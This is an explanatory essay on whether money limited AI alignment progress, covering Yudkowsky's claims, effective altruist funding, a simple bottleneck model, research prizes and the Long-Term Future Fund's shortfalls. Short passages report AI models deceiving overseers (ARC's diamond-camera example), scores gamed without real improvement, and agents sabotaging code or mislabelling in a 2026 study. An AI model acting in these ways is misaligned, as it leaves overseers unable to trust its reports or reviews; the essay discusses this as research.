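# The claim that money isn't the bottleneck for AI alignment progress

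## What was claimed in 2021 and 2022

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Outside the AI companies, much of the money for it has come from donors in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out where their money and careers will do the most good. Around 2021 many of them came to believe that money wasn't the bottleneck, meaning that alignment already had about as much money as it could use and instead lacked the right people.

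The belief mattered for careers because effective altruists had long recommended earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. If alignment had no use for the donations, someone who cared about it would seem to do better by attempting direct work on the problem as a researcher, manager, grantmaker or advocate.

### Yudkowsky's two statements

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the case most bluntly. In early September 2021 he took questions from invited, mostly anonymous participants in an online chat, which MIRI published that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) When one participant asked how he felt about the safety community and its recent growth, he replied, "Very grim."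 He thought almost everybody was steering away from the hard problems and doing work that would predictably be useless once AI became superintelligent.

He named a few exceptions. He thought Paul Christiano's ideas were all wrong, but that Christiano was at least trying to have foundational ones, and "if we had another 10 of him, something might go right." Most of the rest looked to him "mostly fake or pointless or predictable". "Throwing more money at this problem does not obviously help", he wrote, because "it just produces more low-quality work".

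That statement is hedged ("not obviously"), and a few lines earlier he had said he would like more people like Christiano. He also didn't claim that money was useless for everything. Earlier in the chat, Yudkowsky said he had some machine-learning ideas that he could investigate only in closed projects staffed by trustworthy people. An anonymous participant named two obstacles, finding such people and getting enough computing power, and thought more money could solve the second.

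By June 2022 Yudkowsky had dropped the hedge. In point 38 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), his essay giving 43 reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone, he wrote of the AI safety field, "You could pump a billion dollars into it and it would produce mostly noise". He added that the noise would drown out what little progress others were making. This goes further than his claim in the chat, because low-quality work that everyone can ignore only wastes the donor's money, while work that hides good results leaves the field worse off than if the donor had kept the money. He blamed people who pick problems they can publish on and a field that can't recognise real progress, and in point 40 he doubted that paying famous geniuses large salaries would fix it.

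Neither passage contains the slogan, but something close to it appears in *Have You Tried Hiring People?* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong that reprints a comment thread from the blog Astral Codex Ten. In the thread, Daniel Kirmani wrote that he didn't get the "MIRI isn't bottlenecked by money" perspective. He was sceptical of a view other people held about one organisation, whereas Yudkowsky was talking about a whole field.

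His verdict also depends on a high standard for what counts as help. When he dismissed most of the field's output, a participant in the chat objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky answered that he and the participant probably disagreed about how much time was left and how hard alignment was, not about the value of small problems solved over decades. So somebody who expects thirty more years and a moderately hard problem could accept his whole description of the field in 2021 and still think a billion dollars would do a lot of good. His two statements are one expert's judgment, based on forecasts that many other researchers didn't share.

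### How much money there was

In July 2021 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to effective altruists, estimated in *Is effective altruism growing?* that donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement. Two groups of donors made up roughly 85% of it. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna accounted for $22.5 billion, and the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX for $16.5 billion. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gives through Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety.

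This number covered every cause that effective altruists support, including global health and animal welfare, though people later used it as if it were a budget for alignment. Most of it was stock and other assets that the owners intended to give away over decades, and Todd estimated actual giving at about $420 million a year, again for all causes. He warned that the total "could easily be off by $10 billion" and that FTX's value could fall by 80% in a crash. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and in 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth reported in *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* that good projects were short of money.

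Todd argued that money had grown faster than the number of people, leaving what he called a funding overhang in causes concerned with the long-term future, including AI. He illustrated this with figures he described as semi-made-up. If donors had $50 billion in 2021 and could spend 2% a year forever without shrinking the pot, they would have $1 billion a year to spend. Employing 30% of the movement's 7,500 people, or 2,250, at $100,000 each would use $225 million, leaving $775 million a year with nobody to spend it on. The same calculation for 2015, with $10 billion and 2,500 people, leaves $125 million.

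The surplus in this example depends heavily on the cost per person. One commenter in the *Have You Tried Hiring People?* thread said that the recruits MIRI wanted could easily get $500,000 or more at a large technology company. At $500,000 each, Todd's 2,250 people would cost $1,125 million a year, turning the $775 million surplus into a $125 million shortfall. That is an extreme case, since most people whom effective altruist donors employ aren't machine-learning engineers. But it does mean that "we have more money than people" partly reflected what the movement was used to paying.

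In a later talk, 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, Todd said that talking about an "overhang" had probably been a mistake, because listeners concluded that raising money was easy. He preferred to say that plenty of money was available for any project that cleared the funding bar (the lowest expected quality a funder will pay for), but that this bar was still pretty high.

MIRI received about $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020, and in May 2021 it reported two more gifts in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). An anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave $15,592,829, the largest donation in MIRI's history, on the condition that MIRI spend no more than $2.5 million of it a year from 2021 to 2024. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave another $4,378,159. The three gifts total about $27.7 million,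 which was comfortable for a small research nonprofit but less than a thousandth of the $46 billion that some commenters had in mind.

In November 2021 MIRI announced in its newsletter that it would hold no formal fundraiser that year, though it would still take part in donation-matching events such as Giving Tuesday. People reasonably read this as a sign that it didn't need money. *MIRI's 2024 end of year update* later gave two reasons for not holding a fundraiser since 2019. MIRI had received major gifts in 2020 and 2021, and it had scaled back its ambitions in alignment research while it rethought its strategy. It therefore had enough money partly because it had fewer plans to spend it on.

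MIRI began asking for donations again in December 2025, by which time it had moved much of its effort into public communication and AI governance. It set a goal of $6 million and raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds, according to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Moskovitz then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. MIRI expects the larger reserves to let it hire with much more confidence, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that money had never limited it.

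Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, made the clearest statement that money was plentiful, in a thread that *Have You Tried Hiring People?* reprints. He wrote that for people trying to avert catastrophe, "money isn't scarce, but researcher time/attention/priorities is". Part of his evidence was that even his own niche had far too many projects and not enough time. He also told sceptics that MIRI had "a massive pile of funding" and was desperate for more useful research. He called it a mystery why the funding didn't lead to more of that research, and said the explanation he offered was only his "limited understanding".

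### What a bottleneck is

A bottleneck is the input of which a little more would raise output, while more of the other inputs would add little or nothing. Todd's 2021 estimate suggests what the inputs are here. He thought the movement was short of three kinds of skill: researchers who could think of large projects, managers who could run them, and grantmakers who could judge them. Put ideas and management together as "competent teams", add money, and a small model follows. In a given year,

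$$N = \min\left(\frac{M}{c},\; T,\; V\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of good projects that go ahead, $M$ is the money available, $c$ is the cost of a project, $T$ is the number of competent teams, and $V$ is the number of projects that evaluators can vet. $V$ measures grantmaking capacity: how many applications a funder's staff can find, judge and oversee.

The figures below are invented. Each project costs $100,000 and funders have $10 million, enough for 100 projects.

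| Case | Money pays for | Competent teams | Evaluators can vet | Good projects | With another $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few teams | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Many teams | 100 | 150 | 120 | 100 | 110 |
| Slow vetting | 100 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

With few teams, funders pay for all 40 and have $6 million left, so another million only raises the surplus to $7 million. This field is talent-constrained, meaning that it has money left over after paying for every person and project above its standard. With many teams, another million pays for ten more projects. This field is funding-constrained because it has more projects above its standard than money to pay for them. That would change after a second extra million brought the total to 120 projects, because the evaluators couldn't keep up with more.

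The slow-vetting case fits neither label. Funders have $4 million left over, which looks like a talent shortage from the outside, but 20 competent teams go unfunded because nobody has had time to read their applications. A researcher on one of those teams and a grantmaker looking at the bank balance would give opposite but correct accounts of the field.

The model's big simplification is to treat $T$ and $V$ as fixed. In reality a donor can spend money on training researchers, recruiting, or hiring more grantmakers. Suppose that in the few-teams case a donor spends the extra million on a fellowship programme that produces five new competent teams. The next year then has 45 good projects, so the money did help, but more slowly and at twice the price per project. Kirmani raised this point in the Astral Codex Ten thread, puzzled because paying very high salaries seemed to be a well-established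 way of turning money into smart people's time. Most of the disagreement over the slogan is about how much spending can raise $T$ and $V$, and the amount of money unspent at a given time can't settle that.

### Three claims in one slogan

People who said that money wasn't the bottleneck could mean any of these:

- Funders have money left over.
- More money would not produce more real progress on alignment.
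- A given person should do direct work rather than earn to give.

They sound like steps in one argument, but any of them can hold while another fails.

Even when funders have money left over, more money can still help if it comes from someone who will spend it differently. Suppose a foundation has $6 million it can't place, but ignores requests under $200,000 because small grants take as much staff time as large ones. A researcher who needs $40,000 for six months would get nothing from the foundation, but a private donor could fund the work. 80,000 Hours made this point in the article that announced the overhang, noting that Open Philanthropy often couldn't pursue small grants to individuals and that medium-sized donors could find opportunities the largest ones missed.

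Funders can also be out of money when more money would achieve nothing. In the many-teams case, the 50 unfunded teams might all write competent, publishable papers that have no bearing on whether a superintelligent system is safe. The funders would think these projects were good enough to fund and wish they could pay for them, while Yudkowsky would expect the work to be noise. His claim in *AGI Ruin* is about what the work is worth, so a long list of good-looking unfunded projects doesn't refute it, and $46 billion in the bank doesn't support it.

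The career claim depends on the person as well as the field. A salesperson who earns $400,000 a year and has no aptitude for research, management or grantmaking shouldn't take up alignment research, even if alignment has all the money it can use. They would do better to keep the job and donate to something else, such as global health, where Todd thought an overhang was less obvious. A gifted mathematician on a teaching salary might be able to donate $10,000 a year, which would pay for a tenth of a project. Even if the field is badly short of funds and money is the bottleneck, the mathematician would do more good through research than by donating, provided that research would be much better than the weakest project funders currently support.

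The comment that opens *Have You Tried Hiring People?* combines these claims. A reader called seed had understood that effective altruism had $46 billion it didn't know how to spend, "so I should prioritize direct work over earning to give?" That figure was never specific to alignment. The post's author had believed much the same until reading the thread, but now concluded from the same funding that if too few qualified people were applying, the institutions should raise the salaries they offered until enough did.

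## Why money might fail to buy alignment research

Money buys plenty of difficult things, so anyone who expects a billion dollars of alignment funding to produce mostly noise has to explain why. Yudkowsky, Wentworth and Kokotajlo each gave part of an explanation, and together their arguments have four premises: buyers can't tell good work from bad, money won't attract the right people, very few people do nearly all the valuable research, and bad research does damage.

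### Buyers can't tell good work from bad

Wentworth argued in *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020), and again later that year in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, that money can't buy expertise when non-experts can't distinguish it from noise. His example is Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. That same year, a dairy farmer protected his wife and children from smallpox by giving them cowpox, a much milder disease. The king could have paid almost any price for the farmer's knowledge, but thousands of healers claimed to offer protection and he couldn't tell which one was right.

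Rich people could buy better protection from smallpox than this suggests. European doctors were already inoculating people with smallpox itself, which was risky but worked, and Catherine the Great of Russia had hired an English doctor to inoculate her in 1768. She didn't need to understand the treatment, because many patients had already survived it.

Nobody has that kind of track record in aligning superintelligent AI. In point 40 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky used this difference to argue that funders couldn't get great alignment work by paying "legible geniuses" from other fields $5 million each. These people had proved themselves in fields where they could quickly find out whether they were right, and they might do much worse without that feedback. They probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties were. The funders couldn't judge the work either unless Yudkowsky evaluated all of it,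 which he said he didn't have the stamina to do.

In *Have You Tried Hiring People?*, Kokotajlo makes a milder version of the argument. People paid to raise an easily measured number need little supervision. With research, someone has to read the report, check its facts and listen to the argument for why it matters, and the people who can do this are the researchers whose time is already scarce.

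Some invented numbers show how much bad judgement costs. Funders receive 100 proposals at $100,000 each, and 5 of them are good.

| Reviewer accepts | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded | Share that are good | Cost per good project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of good, 20% of bad | 4 | 19 | 17% | $575,000 |
| 95% of good, 5% of bad | 4.75 | 4.75 | 50% | $200,000 |

A larger budget alone doesn't raise the share of funded projects that are good. If ten times the money brought in ten times as many proposals of the same quality, the weaker reviewer would fund 230 of them and 40 would be good, which is still 17%. But the field would have 36 more good projects than before, so poor judgement makes progress expensive but not impossible. Extra money stops helping only if the pool stays at 100 proposals. The 77 that the weaker reviewer turned down include one good one, and funding them all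 to get it would cost $7.7 million.

Kirmani suggested saving reviewers' time by asking for a lot of alignment research, carefully reviewing a small random sample, and rewarding everyone sampled according to the quality of their work. If a proper review takes two days, reviewing ten reports out of 100 takes 20 days instead of 200. Paying ten times as much for each good report in the sample would keep the expected reward the same. This is a decent answer to Kokotajlo, but not to Yudkowsky, since a reviewer who spends two days on a report can still be wrong about what good alignment work looks like.

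Experts disagree about what counts as progress on alignment. *Convincing All Capability Researchers* (2022) proposed paying a thousand leading AI researchers $1 million each to spend three months on alignment, with another $100 million for a solution that alignment researchers couldn't refute. The author expected them to fail and hoped the failure would convince them that the problem was hard. One commenter thought they would more likely come up with a thousand reasons why they had solved it. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky and Christiano had never agreed on whether one of Christiano's own proposals was promising. A third suggested telling entrants what would count as progress and letting a majority of named judges decide. That would make the rules clear, but the money would still go only to work those judges believed in.

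### The right people won't come for money

Kokotajlo thought researchers cared surprisingly little about pay. He argued that if six-figure salaries could draw smart people into alignment, a few outsiders should already have come looking for jobs, perhaps including someone who considered the subject science fiction but had a proof that extended MIRI's work. He had never heard of this happening. He had also heard that Open Philanthropy once tried something like recruiting on LinkedIn, without success.

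But people can't respond to an offer they haven't heard of. Another participant in the thread asked who was offering six figures, and said he might have signed up if he'd known. MIRI said on its careers page that it was hiring less than in recent years, and recommended that would-be research fellows attend a workshop, go to several local meetups and publish new ideas on a forum before applying. A commenter called Froolow spent ten minutes looking for a workshop and found a list that ended in 2018.

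*I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next* (2022) describes applying for a software engineering job in February 2020 and taking a multiple-choice test. MIRI promised to get in touch once the pandemic no longer prevented it from hiring, but never did. An organisation that recruits this way provides little evidence about whether high salaries work.

Froolow suggested paying a search firm, at perhaps $50,000 to $100,000 per hire. *Be careful with outsourcing hiring* (2022) makes the good counterpoint that employers who don't understand hiring can't judge the firm they outsource it to. Its author had watched one firm do things that looked like blunders but would have seemed sensible to most founders. So recruiters help most when the employer can already recognise a good candidate.

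A former MIRI employee who had helped run recruitment gave a different explanation in the comments. MIRI had little management capacity and wanted people who could direct themselves. Someone who joined for $1 million a year might focus on extracting money from funders instead of reducing the risk. MIRI paid its engineers roughly $100,000 to $200,000, perhaps 60% of what Facebook would have paid. The employee's explanation is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's account. If a million-dollar salary would bring in mercenaries, then pay does attract people, and MIRI's difficulty was working out which of them to hire.

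There is little evidence about very large offers. One commenter reported that people had offered leading researchers more than $500,000 a year, though nobody had done so on a large scale. Machine learning academics, who were used to such offers, often declined.

The usual test case was Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician at UCLA. A participant in the hiring thread proposed giving him $500,000 to spend six months a year on alignment, and Kokotajlo replied that people had suggested this many times. In June 2022 a LessWrong user called P. asked whether anyone had done it, and knew of nobody who had. P. quoted Yudkowsky, who said MIRI would "absolutely pay him if he showed up". Yudkowsky's advisers had always told him that money couldn't get people at Tao's level to work on problems that didn't interest them, and he thought experience with university professors had confirmed this.

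P. drafted an email to Tao but didn't send it after hearing that someone with better chances would soon contact Tao. A later commenter asked how that had gone and got no answer. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said on a podcast that he'd mentioned the idea to Tao without telling him the full plan.

Replies to P. offered some counterexamples. Abhinav Kumar, who helped solve the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions, left an associate professorship at MIT for a hedge fund, and Huawei had recruited four Fields medallists. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had said he might spend a year on alignment for $500,000, and soon afterwards announced a year working on it at OpenAI. These people may have moved for the problems or the colleagues as much as for the pay. Still, their moves make it hard to believe that top researchers can't be hired away from their current work, and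 a movement with billions of dollars could have tested this very cheaply by emailing a few mathematicians.

### Very few people do the valuable research

Kokotajlo also guessed that research productivity is extremely uneven. In his illustration, the best people are 100 times as productive as those at the 95th percentile, who are 10 times as productive as those at the 90th, with two more tenfold drops down to the 80th. That makes the best researchers 100,000 times as productive as those at the 80th percentile. People at the 70th have negative productivity. He ended with "Or something like that", so the figures only illustrate the rough distribution he had in mind.

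The scarcity of exceptional researchers is, on its own, a reason to spend more. If one researcher is worth a hundred very good ones, paying that person twenty times the normal salary is a bargain, and so is spending millions on the search. Money could still fail if there is another obstacle, such as the person refusing the job or the funder being unable to identify them.

The second problem gets much worse as good researchers get rarer. Suppose only 1 applicant in 1,000 is good. The better reviewer in the table, who wrongly accepts 5% of bad applicants, would accept about 50 bad applicants for every good one, so about 2% of the people hired would be good instead of half.

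Kirmani replied that gathering talented people and telling them to work on something is a pretty good way to get it done, citing the Manhattan Project and Bell Labs. A commenter objected that the physicists at Los Alamos could already draw on a thriving field and had a concrete engineering problem that could absorb huge amounts of manpower. According to the commenter, the project developed very little new theory, and its leading scientists afterwards returned to institutions that couldn't use so much money or staff productively.

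Another commenter attributed the difference to measurement. A government can buy a bomb because anyone can see whether it works, but someone who pays for alignment research may get work that only resembles it. This argument seems right about the Manhattan Project but is weaker against the example of Bell Labs, where a telephone company's money supported both engineering and basic theory, including Claude Shannon's founding work on information theory.

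### Bad research does damage

If bad projects are merely useless, a donor with billions can tolerate many of them. In the table, the weaker reviewer's 4 good projects justify the 19 bad ones if each good one is worth more than $575,000. Yudkowsky's stronger claim, that noise would drown out progress made elsewhere, holds only if bad projects destroy value. For the weaker reviewer's projects to do more harm than good overall, each bad one would have to undo more than 4/19, or about a fifth, of what a good one achieves. For the better reviewer, each bad project would have to cancel out an entire good one.

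A forgettable paper takes up some reviewers' time and perhaps misleads a few newcomers, but researchers in every field learn to ignore most of what their colleagues publish. Work that speeds up AI capabilities can do more harm. One commenter on the hiring post cited OpenAI, which spent heavily on hiring people to do something about alignment and, in Yudkowsky's view, made the danger worse. The post's author replied that OpenAI had given its staff the wrong incentives, and that one such failure doesn't prove it's impossible to get them right. That's fair, but it relies heavily on the funder's judgement. *Convincing All Capability Researchers* admitted a similar risk in its own plan, since a thousand researchers who had just spent three months thinking about AGI might join the race to build it.

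### Paying afterwards

In point 40, Yudkowsky said he would have more hope, though "not significant hope", if funders separated credible promises of large payments for good work once it is done from upfront funding for people who might produce it later. Paying retrospectively means the funder doesn't have to predict who will succeed, but the funder still has to recognise success, and the researcher needs something to live on in the meantime. One participant in the hiring thread wanted prizes of $10 million for research that Yudkowsky or Christiano judged to have moved the field forward.

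The prizes funders have actually offered were far smaller. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano's *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round* reports more than 40 entries in two months and a total of $15,000 awarded to six winners. The fourth round, in the second half of 2018, drew only 10 entries, although Slepnev's *Announcement* listed $20,000 in prizes. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI won or shared a first prize both times. A LessWrong commenter wrote that, as far as they could see, every winner already worked on alignment full time or had financial support that allowed them to. This fits Kokotajlo's picture of people who don't come for money, but a share of $20,000 is a poor reason for anyone to leave a job.

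In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, ran a larger contest on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report honestly what it knows. In ARC's example, an AI predicts what a security camera will show in a room containing a diamond. If a thief steals the diamond and hacks the camera, the AI might know about the theft and still say the diamond is there, because that is what people watching the video would believe. Entrants proposed ways to train an honest AI, and ARC looked for counterexamples where the training would produce a dishonest one. For instance, some entrants suggested rewarding answers that vary with what is really happening, but an AI could earn this reward by varying its answers at random. ARC gave prizes to proposals that survived every counterexample it had already listed.

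According to ARC's website, an earlier round drew 30 proposals from 25 people, and ARC paid $70,000 for the work of 8 of them. The full contest attracted 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, or about $1,400 per proposal received. It admitted that it had made fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly inconsistent standards. The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, and several contained tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen, but most explored approaches it had already considered. So a modest sum quickly brought in many people who could do competent work on a well-defined problem, but hardly any of them got further than ARC had.

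AI Alignment Awards, a contest on two other open problems, offered up to $100,000 for exceptional entries. The AI Alignment Awards results list seven final prizes from 118 entries, worth $61,000 in total, with the largest at $16,000. Wentworth, one of the judges, said that one $11,000 winner's proposal wasn't particularly promising, though it showed an unusually strong grasp of part of the problem. Nate Soares of MIRI was more positive about an $11,000 impossibility proof concerning AI systems that let people shut them down, which he expected to be useful for analysing other proposals. Soares was a judge from Yudkowsky's own institute, so his view counts against the idea that bought work is all noise. Paying afterwards also let the funders keep their money when nobody produced anything worth $100,000, which is the main attraction of this approach.

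### Rich laboratories and AI researchers

AI companies can spend far more on alignment than any prize fund. *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) describes experiments by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, in training models to behave well when they act on their own. Training on a small set of conversations in which the model advised people about ethical dilemmas cut misbehaviour to zero in a test where the model itself faced dilemmas and could take actions. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs also helped, and the improvement survived later training.

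This is real progress on a problem that Anthropic could measure. But Anthropic also found that training directly on cases resembling the test improved the test score without improving results on separate audits. A funder who paid based on the score alone would have paid for that improvement too. A rich funder can review research better by also paying for audits, which revealed the difference here. Even so, audits of today's models could miss some problems. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that some may not appear until AI is dangerously capable, and that others may come back after a fix that seemed to work.

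AI agents that can do research would change the argument more than higher salaries, because a laboratory can buy their labour as computing power instead of persuading researchers to leave universities. If one agent is excellent, the laboratory can run thousands of copies, so talent would no longer be scarce in the way Kokotajlo described. Anthropic has already used language models for part of the work, to write the documents and stories in its experiments. But the copies would all have the same blind spots, so if one can't identify the hard part of alignment, running more won't help.

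Buyers would still have to tell good work from bad. Suppose agents write 10,000 proposals at $100 each, and 1% are good. The better reviewer from the table would accept 95 good proposals and 495 bad ones, so only 16% of the accepted work would be good. If each proposal takes a person a day to review, at $500 a day, reviewing them all would cost $5 million, compared with $1 million for the research.

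Where a computer can check the answer, most of that reviewing cost disappears. Elsewhere, the laboratory could use other agents as reviewers, but it would have to trust them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes four kinds of alignment failure in leading models acting as autonomous agents, including sabotaging code and mislabelling. A reviewer that did either could approve bad research or reject good research. If people do the reviewing, another $1 million spent on computing power would add 10,000 proposals to review, while the same money spent on reviewers would get 2,000 proposals read.

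## Whether good projects went unfunded

Some grantmakers disputed the claim because they couldn't fund all the projects they thought were good.

### A fund that was short of money in 2021

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) collects donations and makes mostly small grants, many of them to individual AI safety researchers. In March 2021, four months before Todd described a funding overhang, its chair, Asya Bergal, appealed for donations in *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now* (2021). Bergal expected to approve 20 to 30 of the 129 applications in that round, at a cost of $1.5 million to $2 million. That was three or four times what LTFF had spent in any of its last five rounds and would use up most of its balance. Bergal thought the fund might be able to spend $4 million to $8 million that year without lowering its standards, up from an earlier guess of $2 million.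 In its report on the round, *May 2021* (2021), LTFF estimated $3 million to $8 million, compared with the $1.4 million it spent in 2020.

A commenter, xccf, kept hearing that there was "plenty of money for AI safety" and asked what the roughly 80% of applicants facing rejection should make of that. Bergal replied that many of them could come back with a better project, and that lots of people could probably do useful work but needed mentoring the community didn't have the capacity to give.

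Another commenter asked why Open Philanthropy didn't give the fund $1 million a year. That's a fair question, since the gap was a few million dollars and Open Philanthropy's main donors had billions. The movement as a whole did have money to spare in 2021, as people said at the time, but this fund didn't.

### FTX and the reversal of 2023

In 2022 money briefly became much easier to get. The FTX Future Fund opened in February. Stephen McAleese estimates in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (updated 2025) that it gave AI safety projects about $32 million by August. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the fund closed. Recipients had to return many of the donations it had made in the previous three months.

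In July 2023 Wentworth reported in *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* that money had become scarce within the past month or two. Until then, grantmakers had mostly said they could fund everyone they found promising and still have money left. Now Lightspeed Grants, a new funder planning to give away $5 million in its first round, reportedly had far more promising applications than it could afford. Wentworth was relaying casual conversations, but an LTFF manager confirmed in the comments that the fund could use money, and commenters said the same of two research nonprofits, FAR and the Center for AI Safety.

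One commenter thought FTX had caused the shortage in two ways. Its low bar for funding had encouraged many people to start projects, including some good ones that other funders had missed. Then it collapsed, and some promised grants never arrived. Other recipients were afraid to spend their grants in case the bankruptcy process clawed them back. All these people then applied to the remaining funders.

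LTFF published its own figures in August 2023, in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* by Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh. The fund wanted to spend $6.2 million over the next six months and expected about $700,000 from individual donors. Open Philanthropy had agreed to add two dollars for every one donated, which would bring the total to $2.1 million and leave a gap of $4.1 million.

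Lawrence Chan, an LTFF manager, wanted to fund a third to a half of the AI safety projects in a recent batch, but LTFF was on course to fund far fewer. Oliver Habryka, another manager, thought the next $1.3 million would go to some of the best opportunities of Habryka's time as a grantmaker, but was "honestly unsure" about the value of funding beyond about $2 million.

Many of the strong applications came from people who had been through MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with experienced mentors. LTFF had earlier given MATS $316,000. By 2023, so many participants wanted money to continue their research that Habryka listed them as a cause of the shortage, and their applications were better than usual. In the three-input model, money had helped produce more competent teams than funders could then support. This is decent evidence that funding can produce more researchers,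 at least of the kind funders favour.

The emergency was also short. By 13 September donations had brought in about $3.3 million, including the match, and Zhang no longer thought LTFF was very short of money for the next six months, though it could still make good use of more. By 21 December donors had used up the $3.5 million Open Philanthropy set aside for matching, according to an update posted under an announcement by EA Funds (2023), which runs LTFF.

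### What a little more money would have bought

"Above the bar" has a fairly precise meaning at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). One manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5, and others may add their own scores. The fund approves the application if its average score exceeds a threshold. LTFF's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like*, published in August 2023, reports that the threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 after that.

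This makes a shortage easy to miss. The same application, scoring 2.7, would have been funded in June but rejected in August. Anyone who asked in August whether LTFF had unfunded projects above its current bar might have heard that it had none, because the fund had raised the bar until it had enough money for the projects above it.

Acceptance rates are even less help. LTFF funded 13 of 91 applications (14%) in April 2019 and 263 of 878 (30%) between March 2022 and March 2023, for about $9.1 million. The rate doubled over a period that ended with the fund running short. What matters is the quality of the applications just below the line, and LTFF described these by blending real applications into fictional ones:

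| Money raised for six months | Examples of what the fund would add |
|---|---|
| $1 million | Four months' stipend for a physics PhD student moving into AI safety ($7,500); a year for a machine-learning PhD to develop a new way of studying what happens inside AI models ($120,000) |
| $5 million | Nine months for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher ($75,000); a Spanish translation of a blog series about AI ($15,000) |
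| $7.5 million | A year of theoretical research by a computer science PhD whose previous grant had produced little ($85,000) |
| $10 million | Travel for a PhD student to present an alignment paper that the managers didn't think was important ($2,000) |

LTFF was aiming for $5 million, which would have supported people with good credentials and a plausible plan. At $10 million, it would have been paying for conference trips it didn't believe in. Its old funding threshold of 2.0 corresponded to a budget of $7.5 million. Before November 2022, LTFF had never spent that much in six months because it had received too few good applications. In 2023 it received enough, but it no longer had the money.

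LTFF was still publishing such lists in November 2024. In *The Grant Decision Boundary*, it told donors that extra money would fund projects similar to, or slightly worse than, the ones it had narrowly accepted or rejected.

### Short of evaluators and short of cash

Under Wentworth's post, a commenter compared the AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy and LTFF had made in 2022:

| | Open Philanthropy | LTFF |
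|---|---|---|
| Number of grants | 53 | 135 |
| Total | over $70 million | about $5 million |
| Median grant | $239,000 | $19,000 |
| Average grant | about $1.3 million | $38,000 |

If one person can investigate 50 grants a year, whatever their size, that person gives away $65 million a year at Open Philanthropy's average grant size and $1.9 million at LTFF's. So Open Philanthropy mostly left the small stipends to LTFF, which depended on whatever donors gave it.

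Bergal, who worked at both Open Philanthropy and LTFF, wrote in Linch's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything* (2023) that only one person at Open Philanthropy was working full-time on its technical AI safety grants. Bergal estimated that about 10% of LTFF's better applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes, and warned against concluding that a project was poor just because Open Philanthropy hadn't funded it.

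LTFF was also short of evaluators. Habryka estimated that it had the equivalent of about one and a half full-time staff for around 250 grants a year, and applicants waited two months on average for an answer.

Open Philanthropy was the obvious funder to cover LTFF's shortfall, having supplied about 40% of its money in 2022. But in 2023 it replaced its fixed grants with the temporary match, partly because both organisations wanted more distance from each other. Zhang and Parikh argued that researchers should be able to disagree with Open Philanthropy without worrying about their future funding, which is hard if it pays for nearly everything. Open Philanthropy also explained, in a statement that EA Funds published, that the matching money would otherwise probably have gone to other grants in its longtermist portfolio. It therefore had to weigh LTFF's next grant against its own.

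People in Wentworth's thread disagreed about whether Open Philanthropy was short of money. One had asked its staff at a conference, and they had blamed a lack of qualified grantmakers. Another pointed out that it had raised its funding bar after FTX collapsed, which is what a funder does when money is the limit. Both could be true, since a higher bar reduces spending but grantmakers still have to read the applications. The claim that money isn't the bottleneck does seem to have been accurate about Open Philanthropy in earlier years. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) says Open Philanthropy reported that year that its spending on global catastrophic risks had historically been limited mainly by a lack of things to fund.

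The field therefore had no single bottleneck. In the summer of 2023, a physics student might have needed $7,500, while Open Philanthropy needed investigators. One commenter had heard that rich people were approaching AI safety professors who had no good way to spend the money offered.

### From $40 million to $1 billion

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy published a *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical AI safety research, which it called partly an experiment to learn how much demand there was. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months across 21 research areas, and had substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Applicants could start with a 300-word expression of interest.

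The team behind the request ended up granting far more than that. Jake Mendel, in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025), reported that it made $40 million in grants in 2024 and would make over $140 million in 2025. These totals cover all the team's grants, including any outside the request. The team still had only three grant investigators. Mendel wrote that it had tripled its headcount and roughly tripled its grants, and he thought the impact per dollar had stayed about the same.

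If competent researchers had been the limiting factor, new evaluators would have had to fund worse projects. Instead, they apparently found more projects of the same quality, which is what the model predicts when slow vetting is the problem. This isn't strong evidence, because Mendel was trying to recruit grantmakers at the time and was judging the team's own grants, but it fits what Open Philanthropy's staff had been saying since 2023.

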